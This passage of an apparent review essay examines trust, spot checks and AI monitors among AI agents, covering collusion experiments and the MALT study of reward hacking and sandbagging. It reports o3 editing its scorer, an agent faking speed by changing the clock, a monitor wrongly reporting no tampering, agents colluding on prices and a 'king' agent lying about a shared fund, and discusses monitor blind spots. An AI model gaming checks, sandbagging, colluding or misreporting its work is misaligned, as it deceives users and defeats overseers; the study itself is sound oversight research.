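False alarms have the opposite effect on the comparison. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a constant checker has about an 18% chance of wrongly accusing an honest partner at least once in 50 rounds. A truster with p = 0.1 checks far less often, so its chance is about 4%. Spot checks also protect honest partners from the consequences of their own errors.

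Models of reputation can include some errors by observers. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports that cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to survive when observers mistake defection for cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) handles the same mistake by adjusting the rule that turns actions into reputations. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for agents that may cheat, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

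### Users and developers

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the same idea of trust to people who use AI systems and the companies that develop them. Their model concerns people trusting developers, not agents watching agents. Developers produce either safe or unsafe systems. Users have five strategies:

- always adopt the system;
- never adopt it;
- adopt it at first, check every round, and continue only if the last check found it safe;
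- do the same, but check only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row;
- do the same as constant checkers, but after several unsafe rounds in a row stop adopting and check only occasionally for improvement.

In the main settings, a relationship lasts ten rounds, and a safe system gives its user 4 points a round. The user of an unsafe one loses 0.8. The developer earns 4 points whenever a user adopts its system and spends 0.5 to make it safe. If a user adopts an unsafe system, its developer incurs a penalty, v.

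With a penalty of only 0.1, a developer whose users all adopt blindly earns 3.5 points a round from a safe system and 3.9 from an unsafe one. A user who checks will adopt an unsafe system only once, which earns the developer an average of 0.39 points a round over the ten rounds. The developer therefore earns more from a safe system if at least about one user in nine checks and the rest adopt blindly.

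Keeping that one user checking is difficult. When developers are safe, a user who adopts blindly earns 4 points, a constant checker earns 4 − ε, and a user who eventually checks in only 25% of rounds earns 4 − 0.475ε. Every user would rather leave the checking to someone else, especially when checking costs more. In simulations with the small penalty, all developers became safe when the monitoring cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and users stopped using AI.

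Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Everybody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits its users somewhat, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everybody adopts, and developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

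Bashir and colleagues say the good outcome requires both cheap monitoring and strong penalties. Their stability condition for that outcome does not fully support this, since it depends only on the penalty. A penalty above 0.5 keeps developers building safe systems even if no user checks. But penalties alone may not bring a population to the good outcome. When nobody adopts AI, a developer saves the cost of safety and has no unsafe sales to be punished for, so the bad outcome is stable however large the penalty. Users who check can try a system and drop it if it proves unsafe. In the simulations of finite populations, trust-based strategies raised adoption at every monitoring cost.

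The model imposes the penalty on every adopted unsafe system, whether or not anyone has looked for the fault, but real regulators have to find the fault first. If they found half of the unsafe systems, a penalty of 0.8 would average 0.4 per unsafe system, which is less than the cost of safety. Cheap monitoring would therefore help regulators make a sanction credible, as well as helping users choose.

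Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers that learn by trial and error instead of imitation. Safe development then persisted at higher monitoring costs, because some users kept trying strategies that included checks. When agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2.

All of these results leave out the most dangerous kind of partner, a developer that earns trust with a safe product and then replaces it with an unsafe one. In the model, each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout the relationship. The model shows how trust can erode across a whole market, but it is little help in deciding how often to check a strategic agent that has behaved well so far.

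### Who keeps checking when everyone behaves

Perret and colleagues fix the rate of spot checks in advance. An agent that could choose the rate would have a reason to lower it whenever its partners seemed honest. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this choice in a single transaction. Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

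If Alice always paid the programmer $7,000 to simulate Bobble, Bobble would always cooperate and the fee would be wasted. If she never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, she simulates some of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting when Alice trusts it blindly, so it has no preference between cooperating and defecting if she trusts blindly one time in six. A defection costs Alice $100,000, so she has no preference between simulating and trusting blindly when Bobble defects 7% of the time, because her expected loss then equals the programmer's fee.

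If the fee falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, but Alice still simulates five times in six. Cheaper checks make Bobble more honest without making Alice check more often. Alice has to check far more often than the bakery did in the earlier example, because Bobble has no future business to lose in a one-off transaction. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually defects and Alice refuses to deal.

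A company in Bobble's position has a reason to make checks easier. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) suggests that the owner of a robot might make it easier to understand, or subsidise simulations of it, to win a customer's trust. However, Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can leave both sides worse off if cooperation depends on the simulated party's privacy. For example, a wholesaler might refuse to deal if checking its agent would reveal what it charges other bakeries. Their results assume that the AI either can't tell when someone is simulating it or can't react to this.

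Punishing cheats more heavily can weaken the incentive to look for them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" AI that answers questions and an "auditor" AI that decides which answers to examine. The auditor earns a reward for examining a bad answer, pays a cost for every audit, and pays an additional cost if the answer was good. At the point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone,

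share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false alarm cost)

share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / (solver's reward − solver's payoff when an audit exposes a bad answer)

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 point for each audit, and loses another 2 for a false alarm. The solver then gives good answers 75% of the time. If a bad answer gains the solver 1 point and getting caught leaves it 4 points worse off, the auditor audits 25% of answers. Doubling the solver's loss to 8 halves the audit rate to 12.5%, but the share of good answers stays at 75%. Raising the false alarm penalty from 2 to 5 cuts that share to 60%, because the auditor becomes more reluctant to audit.

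These numbers apply to a balance that real agents may never settle into. Agarwal and colleagues find that it is generally unstable, so they adjust the rewards repeatedly during training. In their experiment, where one model wrote code and another checked it, this reduced false or invented output on programming tests by up to 52%. The result partly answers Kolt's objection that fines and prison would not deter an AI agent, because a penalty in training changes the model's later behaviour without needing to deter it. But developers can do this only with agents they train themselves, so the bakery cannot retrain the wholesaler's agent.

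### From pairs to groups

The games described so far match two parties at a time, so they leave out both collusion among many agents and the ways a group can make checks more effective. Suppose forty bakeries buy from one wholesaler, share their findings, and all stop buying if one of them discovers a fraud. If each checks 1% of deliveries at random and the wholesaler cheats all forty at once, there is about a 33% chance that at least one bakery finds out in the first round. A bakery alone would need to check a third of its deliveries for the same protection. The advantage disappears if the wholesaler cheats only one bakery, or if each bakery leaves the checking to the others.

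*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) includes this problem of shared effort. In its group game, players can contribute to a common pool or keep their money, and monitors can force would-be defectors to contribute. When enforcement was expensive, only defection survived. When it was cheap, monitors became dominant, and at intermediate costs they still reduced defection. The result in groups, as in pairs, depends heavily on the cost of checking and of acting on the findings.

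## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Perret and colleagues' model defines the truster as an agent that checks a partner less once the partner has a good record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do the same unprompted, using a survival game in which every check costs money.

### The escape-room game

Four agents, A, B, C and D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent has a puzzle whose answer supplies one part. For the other three parts, it can see who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password built from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with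 four coins and scores the number it has left when it escapes. Dead agents score nothing.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen sets. Nobody announces D's mistakes, so A, B and C have to infer them from two conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check a lot even when they know nothing about their teammates. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. She measured trust by how far checking fell below that baseline when the agents could remember earlier games. The table shows the total checks per game by the three test agents.

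| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with and had a smaller drop, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as much as before.

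Much of the fall in checking has little to do with D, although Chen describes it as trust in a proven partner. Even without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D, or roughly 0.2 a game, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking copies of itself less. Agents tend to start with the first two puzzles and reach D's only in the second or third round, so a team that has learned to escape in the first round has no time for later checks. The figures therefore measure confidence in the whole team, and perhaps a learned habit of finishing quickly.

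### How agents respond to failures

Failures brought some of the checking back. After one wrong answer in the first game, Opus agents' checking settled between their trusting level and their baseline, even though D was right in all ten games that followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to its baseline. Chen reports lasting caution in Sonnet too, but Sonnet made 2.19 checks a game after an early failure and 2.20 with no failure. Its checks did rise, to 2.87, when D was right for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth.

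The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's single early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. The Claude models kept spreading their checks across the team.

Sonnet and Opus aimed more of their checks at agent D when its two failures came close together than when they came further apart. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the share was only 24%, about the same as after a single failure, even though the second mistake was more recent. The shares for Opus were 53% and 37%. Both models made just over two checks a game on either schedule, so clustering changed which agents they checked much more than how often they checked.

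Chen attributes this to agents compressing their memories into a story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable". Her explanation is plausible because each agent's memory was a running summary of earlier games, but she did not test it directly. If she is right, an agent that wants to cheat would do better to space out its offences.

GPT-5.1 and Opus reacted differently when D failed after a record of good behaviour. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, and 82% if D had failed in games 1 and 2. Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after the later failures and 55% after the earlier ones. The failures in games 4 and 5 were also more recent, which makes GPT-5.1's reaction less surprising and Opus's more surprising.

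### Does too much checking make a team less safe?

In every version of the game, GPT-5.1 had the highest average score (2.60 to 3.80 coins) and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest (0.69 to 1.17). In the games with failures, Flash agents made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 agents and volunteered half as often. Flash agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1 agents, and 99% of Flash deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that "mandated maximal checking is not a safety policy", since forcing agents to be suspicious does harm wherever inaction does.

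The rules of the game explain much of this result. An agent can take only one action per round, so an agent that pays a coin to check also gives up its chance to volunteer in that round. If every agent checks in the same round, nobody volunteers and somebody dies.

Suppose one round of checks is enough to find any error. A team that checks first always loses one member. A team that volunteers immediately loses nobody if the password is right. If it is wrong, the team loses the volunteer and, at worst, one more member in the checks that follow. Volunteering first therefore saves lives on average unless the password is wrong more than half the time. If every agent solved all three of the other puzzles before acting, three of the four would be dead by the time anyone volunteered.

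The game also limits the harm from wrong answers, because a wrong password kills only the volunteer. Chen's figures imply that this rash mistake killed about 5% of agents running GPT-5.1, the more trusting model, in each game with failures, compared with under 1% of Flash agents. If a wrong password had killed the whole team, the gap between the two models would have narrowed, although GPT-5.1 would probably still have done better.

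No one in the experiment required checking. Flash chose to check constantly, and it is a smaller model that may have hesitated for other reasons. A direct test would require one model to check everything in some games and let it choose what to check in others.

Chen acknowledges further limits. The puzzles are one- and two-digit arithmetic, so teammates rarely make honest mistakes. D follows a script, so it cannot wait until the others stop checking and then cheat, as the exploiter does in the mathematical models. Each result with a reliable D comes from five runs, and each failure schedule was run ten times.

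The experiment does support the narrower claim that checking can take time as well as money, and that some models keep paying for it even when a partner's record gives them little reason to. How much this matters depends on how much harm a delay would do. The bakery's paying agent can hold an invoice overnight for a second look with almost no harm, but an agent trying to stop a cyberattack can't wait that long.

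The best level of trust also depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins when D was reliable, almost matching GPT-5.1, but only 1.86 when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored only 3.08 when D was reliable, but never dropped below 2.40.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

Chen's agents chose whom to check. Agents might also change their behaviour simply because they know an outsider is monitoring them, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Two sellers compete in a simulated market, each with its prices set by a copy of a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a chain of thought before setting each price. The copies can't exchange messages, but they see each other's past prices over 300 periods.

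Each unit costs $1 to make. If each seller does the best it can against the other, the price is about $1.47, while two sellers acting as a monopoly would charge about $1.93. The researchers scored collusion by profit, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the monopoly level. Agents told only to maximise long-run profit charged an average of $1.67 and scored 0.44.

The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts, or both, to ensure that they were not colluding. They tried the same notices on agents whose instructions hinted at the benefits of cooperating with the competitor, and on agents explicitly ordered to collude.

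| Instructions | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to collude | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Each figure is an average of 20 runs, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The notices lowered the average in seven of nine comparisons, but never by enough to rule out chance. The only clear change was an increase in the score from 0.32 to 0.62 among agents with the hint, when the notice mentioned their thoughts. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, even as the most extreme of nine results. It is hard to explain, because the same agents did not collude more when the notice mentioned both thoughts and behaviour. A model that read the agents' reasoning rated it no more collusive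 than before.

The students in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment gave less when a principal imposed a minimum on them. If this model reacted to surveillance similarly, collusion should have risen throughout the table, but it didn't. The notices didn't reduce collusion much either, possibly because no penalty ever followed, whatever the agents charged.

The researchers also tried real penalties by giving another copy of the model the role of a "Warden" that could fine the sellers. When the sellers were told only to maximise profit, the score fell slightly from 0.44 to 0.39 in a market with two sellers, but rose from 0.15 to 0.31 in a market with three. The researchers had instructed the Warden to fine as little as possible, and its fines in the two-seller market came to about 4% of profits. Collusion had been worth about 18% of profits there, so sellers could collude, pay the fines and still earn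 more than they would without colluding.

Telling agents not to collude affected models very differently. The DeepSeek agents' score fell to 0.19, but their average price rose to $1.90, so buyers paid more while sellers earned less. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 0.20 with the plain profit instruction and 0.00 when also told not to collude. The paper argues that regulators should presume reasoning agents will collude until tests show otherwise. Its GPT-5.4 result suggests this presumption may be too strong for models that follow instructions well.

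### Written rules and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier penalties. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms could each make two goods, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

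Some firms had no rules. Others received a written "constitution" that forbade collusion, but nobody enforced it. A third group had enforced rules. An ordinary program with no language model searched the public market data for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or firms that changed output in step. A firm first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits for good behaviour and use them to reduce their fines. Every round, each firm also received a notice of its status and how to improve it.

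| Result over 90 runs each | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written rules made almost no difference to collusion on average, but they had opposite effects on different models. Collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between Grok-4 Fast firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between GPT-5 Mini firms. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings.

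Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Enforcement deters collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is the expected loss from that penalty. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit for a round from $100 to $120. A fine of 35% would cost $42, so it would deter the firm only if the chance of a penalty were at least 48%. A fine of 100% would need a chance of only 17%. (The actual scheme also set a minimum fine of $200.) The Warden's fines of about 4% would fail this test even if detection were certain.

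The result also bears on Kolt's doubt that fines can deter an AI agent. Fines did change the behaviour of these agents, which had been told to maximise profit and so had something to lose.

Even so, deterrence was far from complete, and many firms evidently kept breaking the rules despite the penalties. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Another 244 requests for suspension failed because the firm had not colluded for enough rounds in a row.

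The experiment does not isolate the effect of monitoring, because the enforced regime combined a monitor with fines, credits and regular notices. Testing a regime with the monitor and notices but no fines would help to separate their effects. The DeepSeek agents' weak response to empty threats suggests that the fines mattered, but that result came from a different model in a different market.

The experiment's measure of success is also a problem, because the final score depends on concentration and specialisation, two of the signs that the program penalised. If firms stopped dividing the market and instead both cut output to keep prices high, the score would not reflect this. Average profits were 16% lower than in the regime without rules, which is some evidence of real competition, though fines may explain part of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might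 learn to game fixed thresholds. They also tuned the penalties in earlier runs of the same market, so the scheme might do worse elsewhere.

### When the overseer has interests of its own

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the regulator could save money by neglecting its duties, unlike the program in the Cournot market. Three copies of one model played a user deciding whether to adopt an AI system, a developer deciding whether to pay for safety, and a regulator deciding whether to pay for enforcement. In some games the user could make adoption depend on the regulator's reputation.

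Buscemi and colleagues found that a reputation scheme had opposite effects in the two models they tested. In single games, it made GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, while Mistral Large agents mostly ended up with a user who refused the system, a developer who ignored safety and a regulator who did not enforce it. In ten-round games, GPT-4o developers and regulators cooperated at first and then less and less, while with Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. A designer who had tried the scheme only on GPT-4o in single games would have thought it worked. Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating governance, and they compare choosing a model to choosing which population to sample in an experiment on people.

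Power can corrupt the arrangement more directly. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a shared fund of $120, from which each could take up to $30 a round for up to 12 rounds. The remainder then doubled, up to the original $120, but the fund collapsed if less than $12 remained. A full fund would refill completely if the agents together took no more than half of it. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the fund going in every run.

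Borah then let one agent, the "boss", see what the others had taken before it chose its own share, with the same $30 limit. The proportion of runs in which the fund survived fell by an average of 53%. It fell by 77% with a "king" who could take everything that was left, and by 87% when the king also told the others the size of the fund and could lie about it. GPT-5 preserved the fund in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Each of these results comes from only five runs per model.

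Neither the boss nor the king was assigned to protect the fund, so the experiment did not test monitors. But a monitor of many agents would often have the same advantages, since it would see what the others do, act after them and perhaps control what they know. The boss is the more worrying case, because it had no right to take more than anyone else. A designer who gives a monitor a wide view of other agents should not also give it a stake in what they share.

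### From simulated groups to deployed ones

In a simulated market, researchers write the demand function themselves, so they can calculate the competitive price and measure exactly how far the agents depart from it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that nobody can do this in a real market, where demand is unknown. Simulations also let researchers change one rule and hold the rest constant. They are useful for refuting general claims, since one group of agents that colluded more after a notice about monitoring is enough to show that such notices are not reliably harmless.

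The same paper argues that simple markets probably understate the danger, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which help firms coordinate. But its own results give some reason for doubt, since adding a third seller under the plain profit instruction cut the collusion score from 0.44 to 0.15. A marketplace with forty suppliers might be even more competitive, or large groups might behave in ways that two or three agents never do. None of these experiments had more than four agents, and none came close to a society in Lee and colleagues' sense.

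The agents also had very little at stake. Their profits, coins and lives were numbers in a prompt, and their choices could not let down a real user or breach a real contract. A model might recognise such a game as a test and behave better than it would in use, or treat it as a game and behave worse. Results also differ so much between models that the size of an effect in GPT-4o or a small DeepSeek model is weak evidence about a newer system.

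For the same reason, Chen's figures of 60% to 85% can't be used to predict how often the bakery's purchasing agent will check its wholesaler. Her method is easier to apply elsewhere, because it needs only ordinary paid access to a model, a partner whose reliability the tester controls, and a memoryless version for comparison. A company could run a similar test on its own agents before deploying them. Chen also suggests that operators use their logs to track which agents check which others once the system is running. A bakery that did this could see whether its purchasing agent had stopped counting the sacks.

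## Tests of how well AI systems judge other AI systems

A company that logs its agents' work, as Chen suggests, must also have the logs read, often by another AI system. Testing such a monitor requires records that people have already sorted into good and bad. *MALT* (2025) is a collection of such records from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and has itself used AI reviewers on agents' logs. It contains 10,919 transcripts, each recording one agent's attempt at a software or research task, and covers 403 tasks and 21 models.

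### Accuracy on labelled transcripts

The labels cover two main kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means cheating on a task, for example by altering the scoring program. Sandbagging means hiding ability, which a model might do if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 acceptable. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking, partly by investigating odd scores and searching for telltale words. It found no clear natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. Another model then removed every mention of those instructions from the written reasoning.

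In METR's test, a monitor read each transcript in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm catches more misconduct but also flags more acceptable runs. METR therefore compared monitors at a false alarm rate of 5%, which was about the most its staff could handle. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Because the test included only about a hundred cases of reward hacking, chance alone could move the 87% figure by six or seven points in either direction.

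In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary by OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was METR's best monitor, so if that figure is right, newer models do not explain the improvement. METR released only 7,179 of its transcripts, so a different selection of cases might explain some of the improvement.

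The monitors did best when the agent stated its plan. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved a programming problem. Instead, o3 edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained the change in its chain of thought. Every monitor that reviewed the run flagged it as reward hacking. According to OpenTools, the monitors missed subtler cases.

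Monitors can also miss obvious cases. METR describes an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead changed the clock, so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster than it did. The monitor, o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0. Its explanation praised the agent's legitimate improvements and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers, which would have reassured anyone who did not read the code.

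Sandbagging is harder to catch than reward hacking because it may leave no trace in the finished work. An agent that cheats on a programming task has to write the cheating code somewhere, but one that fails on purpose can produce the same wrong answer as an agent that lacks the skill. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors became noticeably worse at catching sandbagging but caught reward hacking about as well as before. METR suggests comparing an agent's results across many tasks. If the bakery's purchasing agent overpays for flour once, nobody can tell whether it bargained badly or did not try. A monitor could learn more by comparing a year of its purchases with what similar agents paid.

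These catch rates could be too high or too low for other settings. METR made little effort to get the sandbagging agents to hide what they were doing, and all the agents ran on a single model. But METR gave every monitor the same basic, unrefined prompt, so a developer who refined it could probably build a better monitor. Encouragingly, the monitors did about as well when METR rewrote the agents' reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or in a mixture of languages.

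Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A tester notices a refusal immediately, but in a live system it could stop every agent or let every action through, depending on how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict.

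### When bad actions are rare

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor has an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate. (The rates in the MALT tests apply to whole runs, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | Bad actions | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 49,995 |
| Passed | 20 | 949,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 626 is real. If checking an alarm takes a minute, checking them all takes about 835 hours. The reviewers would probably dismiss some of the 80 real cases, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, it stops nearly 50,000 legitimate actions to prevent 80 bad ones.

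A higher catch rate would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 bad actions would still raise 49,995 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one acceptable action in 12,500. Even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for its own classifier would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

How heavy this burden is in practice depends on how common misconduct is. METR warns that MALT's labels do not reflect that base rate, because it went looking for suspicious runs. From Hall and Thompson's study, OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false alarm rate, a ratio that favourable would require about 3% to 4% of runs to be bad. Cheating on benchmarks may be that common, but a business whose agents committed fraud that often would probably have stopped using them.

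Hall and Thompson conclude that AI monitors do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The difference arises because someone who knows a monitor's error rates can correct a total for them:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the monitor flags 12.5% of runs, the estimated share of bad runs is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. This estimate is accurate even though the monitor has misjudged many individual runs. Of every 125 runs it flags, 80 are bad and 45 are acceptable, so a company that punished every flagged agent would be wrong more than a third of the time.

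The correction is much less reliable when bad actions are very rare. In the example with a million actions, if the true false alarm rate is 5.1% and the company believes it is 5%, the formula gives about 1,430 bad actions instead of 100. A false alarm rate measured on 1,014 acceptable transcripts is uncertain by about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, which makes the estimated share of bad runs uncertain by nearly 2 points. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for misconduct that occurs in several percent of runs, but not for misconduct in one of every ten thousand actions. The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in real work as in the test.

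A second monitor can reduce false alarms by checking the cases the first one flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier of cases that an earlier review had flagged as severe. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 64 of the 80 real cases and reduce the false alarms from 49,995 to about 2,500. A third such monitor would leave 51 real cases and 125 false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon. But if the second monitor flags the same innocent actions as the first, it will remove few of the false alarms.

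### Whether monitors fail together

The same assumption matters when several monitors examine every action and any one of them can stop it. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%). If they always miss the same actions, together they still miss 10%, the same as one monitor alone.

Even partial overlap in what monitors miss removes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions, including a shared blind spot that covers 5%, and their remaining misses are independent. Together they miss just over 5%, about fifty times the 0.1% that three fully independent monitors would miss. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would not bring the rate below 5%.

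*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are. It examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
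| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who used both models as monitors would probably have gained little from the second one.

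Agreeing on a wrong answer is not quite the same as failing on the same questions, and the overlap in failures is what matters for a monitor that only answers yes or no. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of that overlap called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% by chance, if their errors are independent. Error consistency counts only the agreement beyond this:

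error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is. They found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. More capable models might therefore be better monitors individually, but using several together might add less.

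Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity makes a judge lenient. Nine models judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was legitimate, since accurate models resemble one another in giving correct answers. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the large Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

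Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they counted an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. This method produces the bias even if the judge has no loyalty to other models. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any other model, so it overrates weaker models that share its mistakes. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers differ. A monitor's error rates on one agent may therefore not hold for another, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers.

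Both studies used exam questions, and a monitor that looks for fraud might share fewer mistakes with its peers, or more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to how a panel of monitors would work, because it counts how often the members of a panel err on the same item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

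effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

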